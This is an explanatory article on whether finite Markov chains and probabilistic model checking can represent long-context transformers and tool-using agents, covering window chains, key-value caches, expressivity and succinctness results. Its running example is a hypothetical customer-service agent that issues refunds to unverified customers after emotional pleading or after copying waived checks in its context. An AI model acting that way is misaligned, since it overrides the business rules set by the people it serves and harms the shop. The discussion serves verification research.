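# Can finite Markov models represent long-context transformers and agents with memory?

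## What a finite Markov model is, and what it would have to represent

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system is to reach a given outcome, usually one that its builders want to avoid. An engineer describes the system as a finite table of states, with the probabilities of moving between them, and writes the outcome as a formula. A program called a model checker then calculates the outcome's probability from the table, whereas ordinary testing would estimate it from a sample of runs. Engineers have used the method for decades on systems such as network protocols and embedded devices. Its results apply to the real system only to the extent that the table represents that system accurately.

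A faithful table is harder to build for a language model than for a network protocol. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, can read many thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) before it produces the next one. Agents built on transformers also call other programs and keep notes for later. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task.

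### A chain with four states

One example is a customer-service agent for an online shop that talks with customers, looks up orders and can issue refunds, but must not refund a customer whose identity it has not verified. Agents are often tested on customer service. In τ-bench, a widely used test environment described in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), an agent handles simulated retail and airline requests and has to follow business rules before it changes any records. The verification rule is also realistic. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the reasoning of an agent that accepts a matching email address and billing address as sufficient identification under its policy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) includes a check that flags an agent for opening an account based on a name alone.

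Four states can describe the rule. A conversation is in *start* while the agent has neither verified the customer nor issued a refund. It may then move to *verified*, *refunded properly* or *refunded improperly*. Each step is one exchange between customer and agent. The probabilities below and all later numbers about this agent are invented for illustration.

| From | to start | to verified | to refunded properly | to refunded improperly |
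|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.01 |
| verified | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| refunded properly | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| refunded improperly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This table is a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, where the next state depends only on the present one. Each row adds up to 1. *Finite Markov Chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (Pal and Mesikepp, 2025) describes this dependence as a kind of forgetfulness, since how the chain reached a state does not affect where it goes next. Here that means a customer who has spent twenty exchanges without proving their identity has the same 1% chance of an improper refund at the next exchange as a customer who has just arrived. A real agent may well behave differently after twenty rounds of pleading, which this chain cannot represent.

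The chain can still account for the past if a state records it. Whether a refund is improper depends on whether verification happened earlier, so *verified* needs its own state.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain in which an agent or an adversary also chooses an action at each step. In the example, the customer could be the adversary, choosing at the start either to answer the security questions, with the probabilities in the table, or to plead for an exception. Pleading leads back to the start with probability 0.60, to *verified* with probability 0.36, and to an improper refund with probability 0.04. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* also includes a check for this failure, in which agents give way to emotional appeals or threats of escalation. A policy is a rule for choosing the action, and once it is fixed, the MDP becomes an ordinary Markov chain.

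### Asking a question of the table

To ask about outcomes, the engineer attaches labels to states. The label "improper" would go on the last state of the example. The usual language for queries is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), and a simple PCTL query looks like this:

`P=? [ F "improper" ]`

This query gives the probability that a run eventually (`F`) reaches a state labelled "improper", and queries of this kind are called reachability queries. PRISM's *The P operator*, a manual page for one of the main model checkers, lists the variations. Replacing `F` with `F<=3` gives the probability of reaching such a state within three steps. Replacing `P=?` with `P<0.05` turns the query into a claim that is true or false. For an MDP, `Pmax` and `Pmin` give the highest and lowest probability over all policies. The version with a step limit is a bounded property, which covers only the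 first *k* steps of a run. Without the limit, it is an unbounded property and covers runs of any length.

The example is small enough to solve by hand. Let *x* be the probability of ever reaching an improper refund from the start. In one step the conversation goes there directly with probability 0.01. With probability 0.49 it moves to *verified*, from which this chain never reaches an improper refund. With probability 0.50 it remains at the start, where the chance is *x* again. So

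x = 0.01 + 0.49 × 0 + 0.50x,

which gives x = 0.02, or one conversation in fifty. The bounded version gives 0.01 within one exchange, 0.015 within two and 0.0175 within three, so seven-eighths of the lifetime risk falls in the first three exchanges.

If the customer always pleads, the same calculation gives x = 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.10. Gross and Spieker (2026) note in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* that policies that depend only on the current state are enough to attain the highest and lowest reachability probabilities. The two calculations therefore give the bounds for every customer the model allows, including one who alternates between answering and pleading. `Pmin` is 0.02 and `Pmax` is 0.10.

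PRISM and Storm, another widely used model checker, do the same thing with many more unknowns. For a Markov chain they solve a system of linear equations with one unknown per state, and for an MDP each equation also takes a maximum or minimum over the available actions. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on First Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The full game has 22,469 states, and the players win with probability 0.6314 with optimal play. From the same model Storm computes the optimal strategy and the average length of a game, which is between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds depending on strategy.

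Some properties concern the order of events, such as the requirement that verification come before a refund. Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga (2026) explain the standard method for checking these properties in *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*. It pairs every state of the chain with a position in a small automaton that tracks the run's progress through the formula expressing the property. This pairing can multiply the number of states. In the example, the hand-built *verified* state does the same tracking.

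### When a few states can stand for many

A real conversation has far more than four configurations, because the text so far, the contents of the order database and the pending tool calls all vary. A finite abstraction is a finite-state model in which each state stands for many detailed configurations of the real system. In practice it comes with a map, a rule that assigns each detailed configuration to one of these states. For the refund agent, the map could be a short program that searches the log for a successful identity check and for a refund.

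Any such map discards information, which limits the questions we can use the model to answer. In the transcript from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, the agent has verified the customer and then finds a "critical" internal risk level and a watchlist flag on the account, either of which rules out a refund under the policy. The four-state chain would still count a refund to this customer as proper, because verification is the only eligibility condition it records.

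Even for a property that the states do capture, grouping can go wrong, because the grouped process may no longer be a Markov chain. There is an exact condition for when it still is: every member of a group must have the same probability of moving to each other group. Formally, for any two groups A and B and any two states s and t in A,

Pr(next state in B | now in s) = Pr(next state in B | now in t).

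*Strong aggregation of the Markov chains associated with matching models* (2026) calls this condition by its usual name, ordinary lumpability. Model checking also requires all members of a group to carry the same labels. In *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) call a grouping that meets both requirements a probabilistic bisimulation. Every PCTL query then has the same answer on the small chain as on the large one.

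Suppose the start state covers two situations, one in which the customer has given only a name and one in which they have also given a matching email address. If both lead to *verified* with probability 0.49 and to an improper refund with probability 0.01, merging them introduces no error. But if the probability of an improper refund is 0.03 with a name alone and 0.005 with a matching email address as well, no fixed number in the merged row is always right. The correct figure depends on the share of customers in each situation, which depends on what happened earlier in their conversations.

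The exact condition holds much more often in some systems than in others. Volk and colleagues used it to reduce the number of states in the Orchard game by 95%, presumably because the four kinds of fruit are interchangeable. Matsumoto and colleagues consider the condition "often too strong" for realistic chains and give a six-state example in which no two states can be merged. Spork and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily small change in one probability can separate two states that matched before. A neural network computes its probabilities from millions or billions of learned weights, so there is little reason to expect two different inputs to produce exactly equal probabilities.

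Approximate grouping therefore needs a measure of how much two distributions differ. The standard one is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two distributions give to each outcome. Pal and Mesikepp show that it equals the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two distributions. In their example of a random walk on a ring of five points, the walker's position after three steps is at distance 0.35 from the uniform distribution, so the probability that the walker is in any set of points differs by at most 35 percentage points between the two.

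In the refund example, suppose the true probabilities from the start are 0.50, 0.47 and 0.03 instead of the table's 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The total variation distance is only 0.02. But because the conversation can return to the start and face the error again, the true probability of an eventual improper refund is 0.03 / 0.50 = 0.06, three times the computed value.

Volk and colleagues found a similar effect in the board game. They let the probability of each face of the die lie anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36, which keeps the die within a distance of 1/12 of a fair one. The best achievable chance of winning then ranged from 0.4315 to 0.7961, and they say that changing the die mattered far more than the players' strategy.

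### The system behind the table

A finite model of the refund agent first has to represent the transformer that writes its replies. Given a sequence of tokens, the transformer computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software samples one, appends it to the sequence and repeats this until a special stop token appears. The context window is the largest number of tokens the transformer can read when it predicts the next one. A single exchange in the four-state chain may take hundreds of these token steps, so the chain combines many steps into one as well as omitting detail.

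During generation, the software also maintains a key-value cache, which stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes a token's query as the information it is looking for, its key as what it offers, and its value as the content it contributes. To process a new token, the transformer compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens up to that point and takes a weighted average of their values. The earlier keys and values do not change between steps, so the software can store them. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that this reduces computation but uses more memory. The cache grows with every token, but it is computed from the tokens, so a state that records every token in the window also determines the cache, as long as the software keeps or recomputes it faithfully.

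In-context learning, a model's adaptation to examples in its context without any change to its weights, is harder to see from outside. If the window holds five earlier cases in which staff waived the identity check for regular customers, the agent may start to waive it too, and the 0.01 in the table would then be wrong. A state that records only whether the customer is verified does not capture this change.

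An agent is a loop around the transformer. Dantas and colleagues define such agents as systems in which the language model selects and sequences tool calls, sub-tasks or robotic actions. At each turn, a program assembles the context from the instructions, the conversation and any relevant records, and the model generates text. If the text contains a tool request, such as one for the shop's refund system, the program executes it and adds the result to the context. The model may also write working notes in a scratchpad that the customer does not see. Many agents also have external memory, which is text or data that the agent stores outside the context window and can read back later, possibly in another session. For example, an "identity confirmed" note that the agent saved on Monday can lead to a refund on Thursday in a conversation that contains no identity check.

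There are three views on whether a finite table can represent all this. The first is that an exact finite model always exists, because a window of fixed length over a fixed vocabulary has finitely many possible contents. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) uses those contents as its states. The second is that the exact model is too large to use. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) counts about T^K states for a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens. The third is that a small model, perhaps learned from records of the agent's own runs, is enough for a chosen property such as the refund rule.

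## The view that an exact finite model always exists

A transformer has a fixed vocabulary of T tokens and a fixed context window of K tokens, so only finitely many strings fit in the window. Its weights do not change during use, so each string always gives the same probability distribution over the next token. In principle, a table listing every string with its distribution would completely describe what the model does.

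*Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, by Oussama Zekri, Ambroise Odonnat and colleagues, formalizes this observation as a theorem. The proof uses only the fact that the network takes in a string and returns a probability for every possible next token, so it covers any model that generates text one token at a time.

### Building the window chain

The window chain has one state for every token string that fits in the context window. Zekri and colleagues illustrate it with a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three tokens. There are 2 strings of one token, 4 of two and 8 of three, which makes 14 states.

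While the string is shorter than the window, each step adds a token at the end. The chain can move from 01 only to 010 or 011. If the model gives the token 1 a probability of 0.7 after 01, the row for 01 has 0.7 in the column for 011, 0.3 in the column for 010 and zeros elsewhere. Once the string fills the window, the software deletes the oldest token before adding each new one.

| Present state | Next state if the model writes 0 | Next state if the model writes 1 |
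|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 01 |
| 01 | 010 | 011 |
| 011 | 110 | 111 |
| 111 | 110 | 111 |

Each of the 14 rows has at most two non-zero entries, so at least 168 of the 196 entries are zero. The six short strings are transient states, which a run passes through as the text grows and never revisits. After that, the run stays among the eight full strings. If the model gives both tokens a positive probability after every string, a run can get from any full string to any other, so the eight form a single recurrent class, a group of states that a run keeps revisiting and never leaves.

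The sequence of tokens a language model generates is not a Markov chain, because the next token depends on more than the last one. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, therefore takes the whole context window as the state. The sequence of windows is a Markov chain, since the current window contains all but one of the next window's tokens and sets the probabilities for the remaining one. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* uses the same idea and fills unused places with a padding symbol, so that every state has length K.

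This model covers in-context learning. Any waived identity checks in the refund agent's window are part of the state, and the row for that state includes the higher probability of an improper refund. The model covers a scratchpad in the same way, as long as it stays inside the window.

The window chain describes a model that continues its own text, so it needs adjusting for a conversation, where the refund agent also receives tokens from the customer. If the customer is the adversary, the chain becomes an MDP on the same states, in which the customer acts by adding a token of their choice.

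The table is exact only if the window alone determines the next-token distribution. Decoding settings such as temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours likelier tokens, must therefore stay constant or become part of the state. The state must also include anything else the sampler uses, such as a list of words to avoid because they appeared in text that has left the window.

### Long runs and the stationary distribution

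Zekri and colleagues claim more than the existence of the chain. A stationary distribution is a distribution over states that a further step leaves unchanged. They prove that the window chain has exactly one, and that every run converges to it whatever the prompt. The proof rests on softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, which gives every token a probability above zero. The model can therefore write any K tokens in a row, and so get from any full string to any other in exactly K steps. Let ε be the smallest of these K-step probabilities. After n steps, for any n of at least K, the probability of being in a given state differs from its stationary value by at most

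(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete windows in n steps.

They also trained a small GPT-like network on a sequence of 40 binary digits in which each digit is 0 if the three before it have an even sum, and 1 otherwise. They prompted the network with all 14 binary strings of one to three digits to get the full transition table of its Markov chain. At temperature 1 the chain needed about 300 steps to reach its stationary distribution, and at temperature 2 about 30. At temperature 0.2 it had not reached it after a million steps.

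These two results are much weaker for deployed models because both need every token to have positive probability. Top-p sampling, which Aboulalaâ describes as the default in deployed conversational systems, breaks that condition. It keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold, typically between 0.9 and 0.95, and gives all other tokens probability zero. Then ε can be zero, and the bound becomes 1, which holds for any two probabilities.

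There can also be more than one stationary distribution. A network that had learned the digit rule perfectly and always chose the most likely digit would write zeros forever from the prompt 000. From 010 it would alternate between 010 and 101, and from 001 it would cycle through 001, 011, 110 and 100. Each loop has its own stationary distribution, so the network's long-run output would depend on the prompt. More recent papers explicitly state conditions that rule this out. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) derives a unique stationary distribution for n-gram models, which predict each token from a fixed number of preceding ones, only if every context can eventually lead to every other and the chain has no fixed period. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) assumes both conditions for language models.

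Real generation also stops, and Aboulalaâ models this by treating the end-of-text token as absorbing, so a run that reaches it stays there. If a run can always reach that token, the only stationary distribution puts all its probability on finished text and gives no information about the text's content.

Even when every token keeps a positive probability, ε is too small for the bound to be useful. The K-step probabilities from any state to the T^K full strings add up to 1, so the smallest of them, and therefore ε, is at most 1/T^K. Suppose the two tokens in the small example are fair coin flips, so that ε is 1/8. The bound then falls below 0.01 only after 54 tokens, although the chain reaches its stationary distribution after exactly 3. For a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a window of 4,096, T^K is about 10^20,923, and the bound stays above one half until the run is more than 10^20,900 tokens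 long. Zekri and colleagues illustrate the bound with ε = 10^-6, but ε can be that large only if there are at most a million full strings.

A sharper standard argument replaces 2ε with T^K × ε, which gives the right answer for the coin but does not help with a language model. If, after every string, some token has less than a tenth of the probability it would have in an even split, T^K × ε is below 10^-4,096 for the same window.

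None of this affects the transition table itself. Top-p sampling only adds zeros to it. A model checker uses the transition probabilities, not the stationary distribution, to look for improper refunds, so the refund agent needs only the part of the theorem that still holds.

### The key-value cache

A server that runs a transformer stores much more than the tokens in the window. Suppose a transformer has about 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, and each layer keeps eight key vectors and eight value vectors for every token. If each vector has 128 numbers of 16 bits, the key-value cache takes 32 × 16 × 128 × 16 bits per token, or about 1 million. A window of 4,096 tokens takes about 4.3 billion bits, so a Markov model that treated every pattern of those bits as a possible state would have about 2^4,300,000,000 states.

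Almost none of those patterns can occur. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are only about 2^69,500 strings of up to 4,096 tokens. Each string always produces the same cache if the hardware does the arithmetic the same way each time, so the cache adds no states to the window chain.

The tokens in the window no longer fully determine the next-token probabilities if the server evicts old tokens from a full cache without recomputing the remaining vectors. From the second layer upwards, a token's key and value are computed from the output of the layer below, which already includes information from earlier tokens. In a two-layer model with a window of three tokens, for example, the texts 0110 and 1110 both leave the window 110. If the software recomputes everything from those three tokens, both runs have the same next-token probabilities. If it only deletes the first token's vectors, the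 second-layer vectors of the next two tokens still depend on whether that token was 0 or 1. The probabilities can then differ even though the window chain puts both runs in the same state. Zekri and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the output as a function of the last K tokens alone, which amounts to recomputing.

A larger exact model still exists when the server always keeps the most recent K tokens. This is a form of local attention, in which each token draws only on a fixed number of tokens just before it. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, show that the result of purely local attention depends only on a fixed-length stretch at the end of the text. Each layer can carry information K − 1 tokens further, so with L layers the stretch is at most L(K − 1) + 1 tokens, if the model's information about positions depends only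 on the distance between tokens. That is 5 tokens in the small example. For the 32-layer model, the exact state is the last 131,041 tokens, although the server holds vectors for only 4,096.

Under some other eviction rules, no fixed number of recent tokens is sure to be enough to define the state. For example, if the server keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, a token that stays in the cache for a long time can pass on information from text arbitrarily far back. The safe choice of state is then the content of the cache itself. The number of states is still finite, but the comparison with 2^69,500 no longer applies.

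### Rounding, and inputs of any length

A second argument for a finite model does not require a limit on the context window. Computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits, so each vector inside a transformer can take only finitely many values. This alone does not prove that a finite model exists, because a transformer stores more vectors as its input gets longer. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a finite automaton can still do everything the transformer does on inputs of any length. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between finitely many states according to fixed rules.

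The proof depends on how attention computes sums in finite precision. A token's attention weights on earlier tokens sum to about 1, and the computer cannot store a positive weight below a certain size, so only a bounded number of weights can be above zero. The softmax denominator is a sum of non-negative numbers, and because the computer rounds after each addition, the model cannot use this sum to count without limit. The model can still detect whether a certain kind of token occurred earlier.

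Li and Cotterell make this precise with temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. Their transformers can recognise exactly the sets of strings definable in a fragment whose only temporal operator means "at some earlier position". The refund rule fits this fragment because an improper refund is one with no identity check at an earlier position. The matching automata are those that never return to a state after leaving it, and the four-state refund chain also has this form.

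A slightly different rule falls outside the fragment. Suppose customers can log in and out repeatedly, and a refund is proper only while they are logged in. An automaton for this rule has to switch back and forth between two states, so no transformer of the kind Li and Cotterell analyse can follow the rule correctly at every length.

They tested the theory on twelve sets of strings, five inside the fragment and seven outside it. For each set, they trained a five-layer transformer on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of 41 to 500. They did 15 runs per set, varying the random seed and the learning rate, and counted a set as learned if at least one run classified every test string correctly.

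| Strings to recognise | Inside the fragment | Best accuracy of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| begin with b | yes | 100% |
| contain an a | yes | 100% |
| contain an a and, somewhere later, a b | yes | 100% |
| end with b | no | 64.8% |
| contain a b directly after an a | no | 62.1% |
| consist of ab repeated | no | 87.7% |
| contain an even number of b's | no | 52.1% |
| consist of a's and then equally many b's | no | 83.3% |

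The transformer reached 100% on all five sets inside the fragment, but at most 90% on any set outside it. An LSTM, an older network that reads a string while updating a memory of fixed size, reached 100% on all twelve sets, so the training data were sufficient. When Li and Cotterell trained transformers to generate strings, the best runs chose a permitted symbol every time for two sets inside the fragment and 98.3% of the time for one outside.

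The experiments match the theory closely but do not confirm the mechanism in the proof. Li and Cotterell point out that they used 32-bit numbers and that no test string was long enough for the attention weights to round to zero. The failures at these lengths must therefore come from the architecture or from the solutions training finds, not from this rounding.

Under Li and Cotterell's assumptions, a transformer cannot detect whether a string ends with b because they leave out positional encodings, the signals that mark each token's position. They show that any such encoding adds statements about positions to the logic, but they leave open which statements the common encodings add.

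Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) have since studied rotary encodings, which most current language models use, in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*. A rotary encoding rotates each token's query and key vectors by angles that grow with the token's position. If the rotations repeat after a fixed number of positions, the logic gains only statements such as "this position is even", and a finite automaton can still represent the model. In the conventional version, the rotations never repeat. For that version, they prove only that the model can imitate looking back a fixed number of steps, within a range that depends on the precision. With none of the conventional settings they tried did the model learn to recognise even-length strings longer than those in the training data. The automaton result for all lengths is therefore proved only for a modified rotary encoding, not for the one in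 common use.

Where rounding happens also matters. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, 2023) also assumes fixed precision, but has the network average over the whole input exactly and round afterwards. The logic it gives as an upper bound can express that a string has equally many 0s and 1s, which no finite automaton can check for strings of every length, so the result does not guarantee a finite automaton. Rounding after each addition is closer to what hardware does, which favours Li and Cotterell's version.

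### Models that read their own output

In the recognition experiments, a model reads an input and gives a verdict without writing anything in between. But a language model reads its own output, which can serve as working memory. Li and Cotterell extend their theorem to language models by showing that the same logic describes the next-token distribution after any prefix. A finite automaton can therefore track everything about the prefix that affects the next token, whether or not the model wrote the prefix. Each sampled token moves the automaton to its next state, so the automaton's states form an exact Markov chain for generating text of any length.

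That chain assumes that the model always sees the whole text. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) instead considers a fixed-precision transformer with a sliding window, whose length may grow with the length of the input. This model can use its window as a queue, reading the oldest token and writing a new one at the end. The paper proves that it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with memory proportional to the window length. One half of the proof simulates the transformer on a machine that stores the most recent tokens, which is the same information as a state of the window chain.

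With a fixed-length window, that buffer has finitely many possible contents, so the exact model is finite. If the window can grow without limit, no single finite model covers every input. *Position* (2026) argues that a growing window describes a family of ever larger systems, whereas a deployed model has one fixed window and relies on other software to select what goes into it. The exact chain therefore covers the transformer in any deployed agent, but not a store of text that outgrows the window. The chain's existence does not mean that anyone could write it down.

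## The view that the exact model is too large to use

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context window of 2,048 tokens. Its window chain therefore has about 10^9,628 states, and each full window can lead to 50,257 others. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* puts the number of non-zero transitions at about 10^9,632 and compares it with the 5 × 10^11 tokens in the model's training data. Even if each of those tokens had followed a different context, training would have covered at most one in 10^9,616 rows of the transition matrix. The network fills in the other rows by generalising, and tests could sample only a negligible share of them.

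Many current models have far longer windows. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a window of a million tokens, the chain has about 10^(5.3 million) states. Each extra token in the window multiplies the number of states by 200,000, so a computer 200,000 times as powerful could handle only one more token.

A model checker does not have to store the transition table, because the network can compute any row when needed. But the standard method still needs one unknown for every reachable state, and every full window is reachable because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability.

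### Why a compact encoding does not help in the worst case

Model checkers often handle systems too large to list by working on a compact description, such as a formula that covers millions of states at once. A transformer is also a compact description, since a few billion weights determine every row of its transition table. If a method could reason directly about the weights, or turn them into a small automaton, nobody would need to list the states. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, prove that no method can do either efficiently for every transformer.

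Their proof uses a simplified transformer with unique hard attention. Each position takes information only from the position with the highest score, whereas a real transformer averages over many positions. If several positions tie, a layer picks the leftmost or the rightmost.

The core of the proof is a counter. In their four-bit example, the transformer accepts only strings that count from 0000 to 1111, with a letter and a # after each number:

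`0000a#0001b#0010c#0011b# … 1111b#`

Only certain letters may follow a given letter. For example, b may follow a. To check the count, each # attends to the most recent earlier # and compares the four bits before each. The new number is right if one bit has changed from 0 to 1, all less significant bits from 1 to 0, and the rest are unchanged. A second attention step compares each letter with the previous one, and two more checks cover the first and last numbers.

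The shortest string this transformer accepts has 16 blocks of 6 symbols, or 96 in all. For a version with N bits, the shortest string has 2^N × (N + 2) symbols, while the transformer's size grows only polynomially in N. With 20 bits, the shortest string would have about 23 million symbols.

Bergsträßer and colleagues then treat each full count as a row of 2^N cells and stack the rows into a grid. A # can attend to the most recent earlier # with the same number, which marks the same column in the previous row. The transformer can therefore compare every cell with its neighbour in the row and with the cell above it. These comparisons are enough to check the record of a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer, if each row holds the machine's memory after one more step.

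The chosen machine counts in binary using 2^n bits of memory. It needs at least 2^(2^n) steps to get from all zeros to all ones, and the transformer accepts only a complete record of the run. For n = 4, the record has at least 65,536 rows. For n = 10, it has at least 2^1,024 rows, or about 10^308.

If a finite automaton visits the same state twice while reading a string it accepts, we can cut out the part in between and it will accept the shorter string. The shortest string it accepts therefore has fewer symbols than the automaton has states, so an equivalent automaton for n = 10 needs more than 10^308 states. In general, the smallest equivalent automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer.

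Checking a transformer's weights directly can also be hard. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a transformer accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input, here the transformer. Under standard assumptions, the worst cases take doubly exponential time. Deciding whether two transformers accept the same strings is equally hard.

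Suppose "accept" means that a model approves an improper refund. The shortest conversation that triggers the approval can then be doubly exponentially long, in which case testing every conversation of practical length would not reveal the problem.

A deployed model with a fixed window cannot read the longest of these inputs, at 10^308 tokens. But the plain counter can still cause problems within a long window. With 15 bits, the shortest string it accepts has 557,056 symbols. If each symbol is one token, that string fits in a million-token window, and no test on shorter inputs would find it.

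There are good reasons to doubt that real models reach this worst case. The doubly exponential construction needs layers that pick the most recent matching position. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the emptiness problem is in NEXP, which is probably easier than EXPSPACE, if all layers look only backwards and pick the leftmost tied position. These restricted transformers express exactly the "at some earlier position" logic that Li and Cotterell found for softmax transformers without positional encodings. It is still unknown how succinct softmax transformers are. The counters are also hand-built, and the evidence on whether training finds such solutions is mixed. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode large counters and may therefore be easier to verify.

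### From a transformer to a weighted automaton

An approximate automaton might be much smaller than an exact one. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to extract one. A weighted automaton is a finite automaton whose transitions carry numbers. It evaluates a string by multiplying the numbers along each path that spells the string, then adding the products. A Markov chain that emits text is the special case in which the numbers are probabilities.

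Their method first rewrites the transformer as a recurrent network, a type of model that includes the LSTM. It then uses a Hankel matrix to extract the automaton from that network's outputs. This matrix has a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending, and each entry is the network's output on the two joined together.

The smallest weighted automaton needs as many states as the rank of this matrix, which is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. Suppose the output is 1 if a transcript contains an identity check and 0 otherwise. All beginnings that contain a check have the same row, which is all ones, and all other beginnings share a row with ones only where the ending contains a check. The matrix has infinitely many rows but rank 2, so two states are enough.

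The full matrix is infinite, so Agarwal and colleagues use only beginnings and endings of at most θ tokens. They use a singular value decomposition to write the resulting matrix as a sum of simple pieces, keep the r largest, and calculate an automaton with r states from them. If the matrix has rank r and the arithmetic is exact, the automaton matches the network on all strings of up to θ tokens. Otherwise, the error on each string is at most proportional to the size of the discarded part.

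They then bound the total error as

distance(automaton, Q) ≤ ε + γ + 2δ.

Q is the target distribution over strings, and distance is twice the total variation distance. The recurrent network is at most ε from Q. The automaton's probabilities for strings of up to θ tokens differ from the network's by at most γ in total. Q gives longer strings a total probability of at most δ.

The bound is slightly too small because the automaton may also give probability to long strings. Suppose the network matches Q exactly and Q never produces more than θ tokens, so ε and δ are zero. If the automaton moves a probability of γ from short strings to long ones, the distance is 2γ, but the bound gives γ. Doubling ε and γ corrects the bound, provided that the automaton's outputs form a probability distribution. The decomposition does not guarantee this because it can produce negative weights, which PRISM or Storm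 could not use as transition probabilities.

The computation and memory required are a bigger problem. The number of strings grows as T^θ and the number of matrix entries as T^(2θ). For a vocabulary of T = 200,000 tokens and θ = 2, there are about 4 × 10^10 strings and 1.6 × 10^21 entries, and the decomposition takes time proportional to the cube of the number of strings. The method also needs another matrix of the same size for every token. Agarwal and colleagues did not run it on any real transformer, and give these requirements as the reason.

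The first step is a recurrent network that covers a single attention layer. The layer takes a weighted average of the earlier tokens' values, with weights e^(q·k), where q is the current token's query and k is the earlier token's key. The network reads the earlier tokens in order and keeps two accumulators: the logarithm of the sum of the weights so far and a combination of the values so far.

The construction has a small mistake. The update rule for the values already produces the normalised average, but the output step divides by the sum of the weights again. For two tokens with keys 0 and 1, values 2 and 4, and a query of 0, both weights are 1, so the correct average is 3. The accumulators reach this value, but the output step then divides it by 2 and returns 1.5. Removing that division fixes the theorem.

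The other problem is harder to fix. Both accumulators depend on the last token's query, so the network needs that query before it reads the first token. Each new token changes the query, and the old accumulators do not contain enough information to adjust. In the example, swapping the two values leaves both accumulators unchanged for a query of 0. But for a query of ln 3, the weights are 1 and 3, so the correct average is 3.5 with the original values and 2.5 with the swapped ones. The network therefore cannot use the accumulators as a state that it updates token by token during text generation. It would have to reread the whole text for each new token.

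One way around this is to track a separate pair of accumulators for every possible query. In the layer that Agarwal and colleagues analyse, the query depends only on the current token, so there are at most T possible queries. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the accumulators hold about 819 million numbers. The memory no longer grows with the text, but at 16 bits per number it has 10^(3.9 billion) possible bit patterns, far more than the number of possible strings in the million-token window. If queries also depend on position, the number of accumulators grows with the length of the text. From the second layer upwards, a query also depends on the earlier text, so there can be nearly as many queries as texts.

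Linear attention, a variant of the architecture, avoids the problem by replacing e^(q·k) with a product of one function of the query and one of the key. The query then factors out of the sum. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) writes the result as two running sums. Each new token updates them with a constant amount of computation, and every later query uses them. The sums are a token-by-token state, but they belong to a different kind of model. The state is also large. If the keys and values have 64 numbers each, the two sums have 4,160 numbers, and at 16 bits each they have about 10^20,036 possible settings.

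### How many texts are likely

A common reply to these counts is that real text reaches very few of the states. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* illustrates this with "The cat sat on the mat", whose words make no sense in another order. If about b tokens can plausibly follow any context, the number of meaningful windows is about T × b^(K−1) instead of T^K. The paper assumes that b is much smaller than T but does not measure b.

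Even a tiny b leaves far too many states. With b = 2, there are 2^1,000, or about 10^301, ways to continue a prompt by 1,000 tokens. The paper's formula also counts a free choice of the first token, which brings the total for a 1,000-token window to about 10^306.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures a similar quantity in Llama models, the branching factor B. B is the exponential of the average entropy per token, which equals the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty. B^N is the effective number of texts of N tokens. The study sampled 50 outputs per prompt, on tasks ranging from exam questions to story writing. Instruction-trained models had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models. At the start of a response the difference was sometimes much larger, with 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the instruction-trained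 one. B also usually fell as the text went on.

An average factor of 1.2 per token still gives about 10^79 effective texts over 1,000 tokens. The average would have to be under 1.014 to keep the number below a million. Long, predictable stretches of output might come close to that, so this reply is much better than the one that assumes a value for b.

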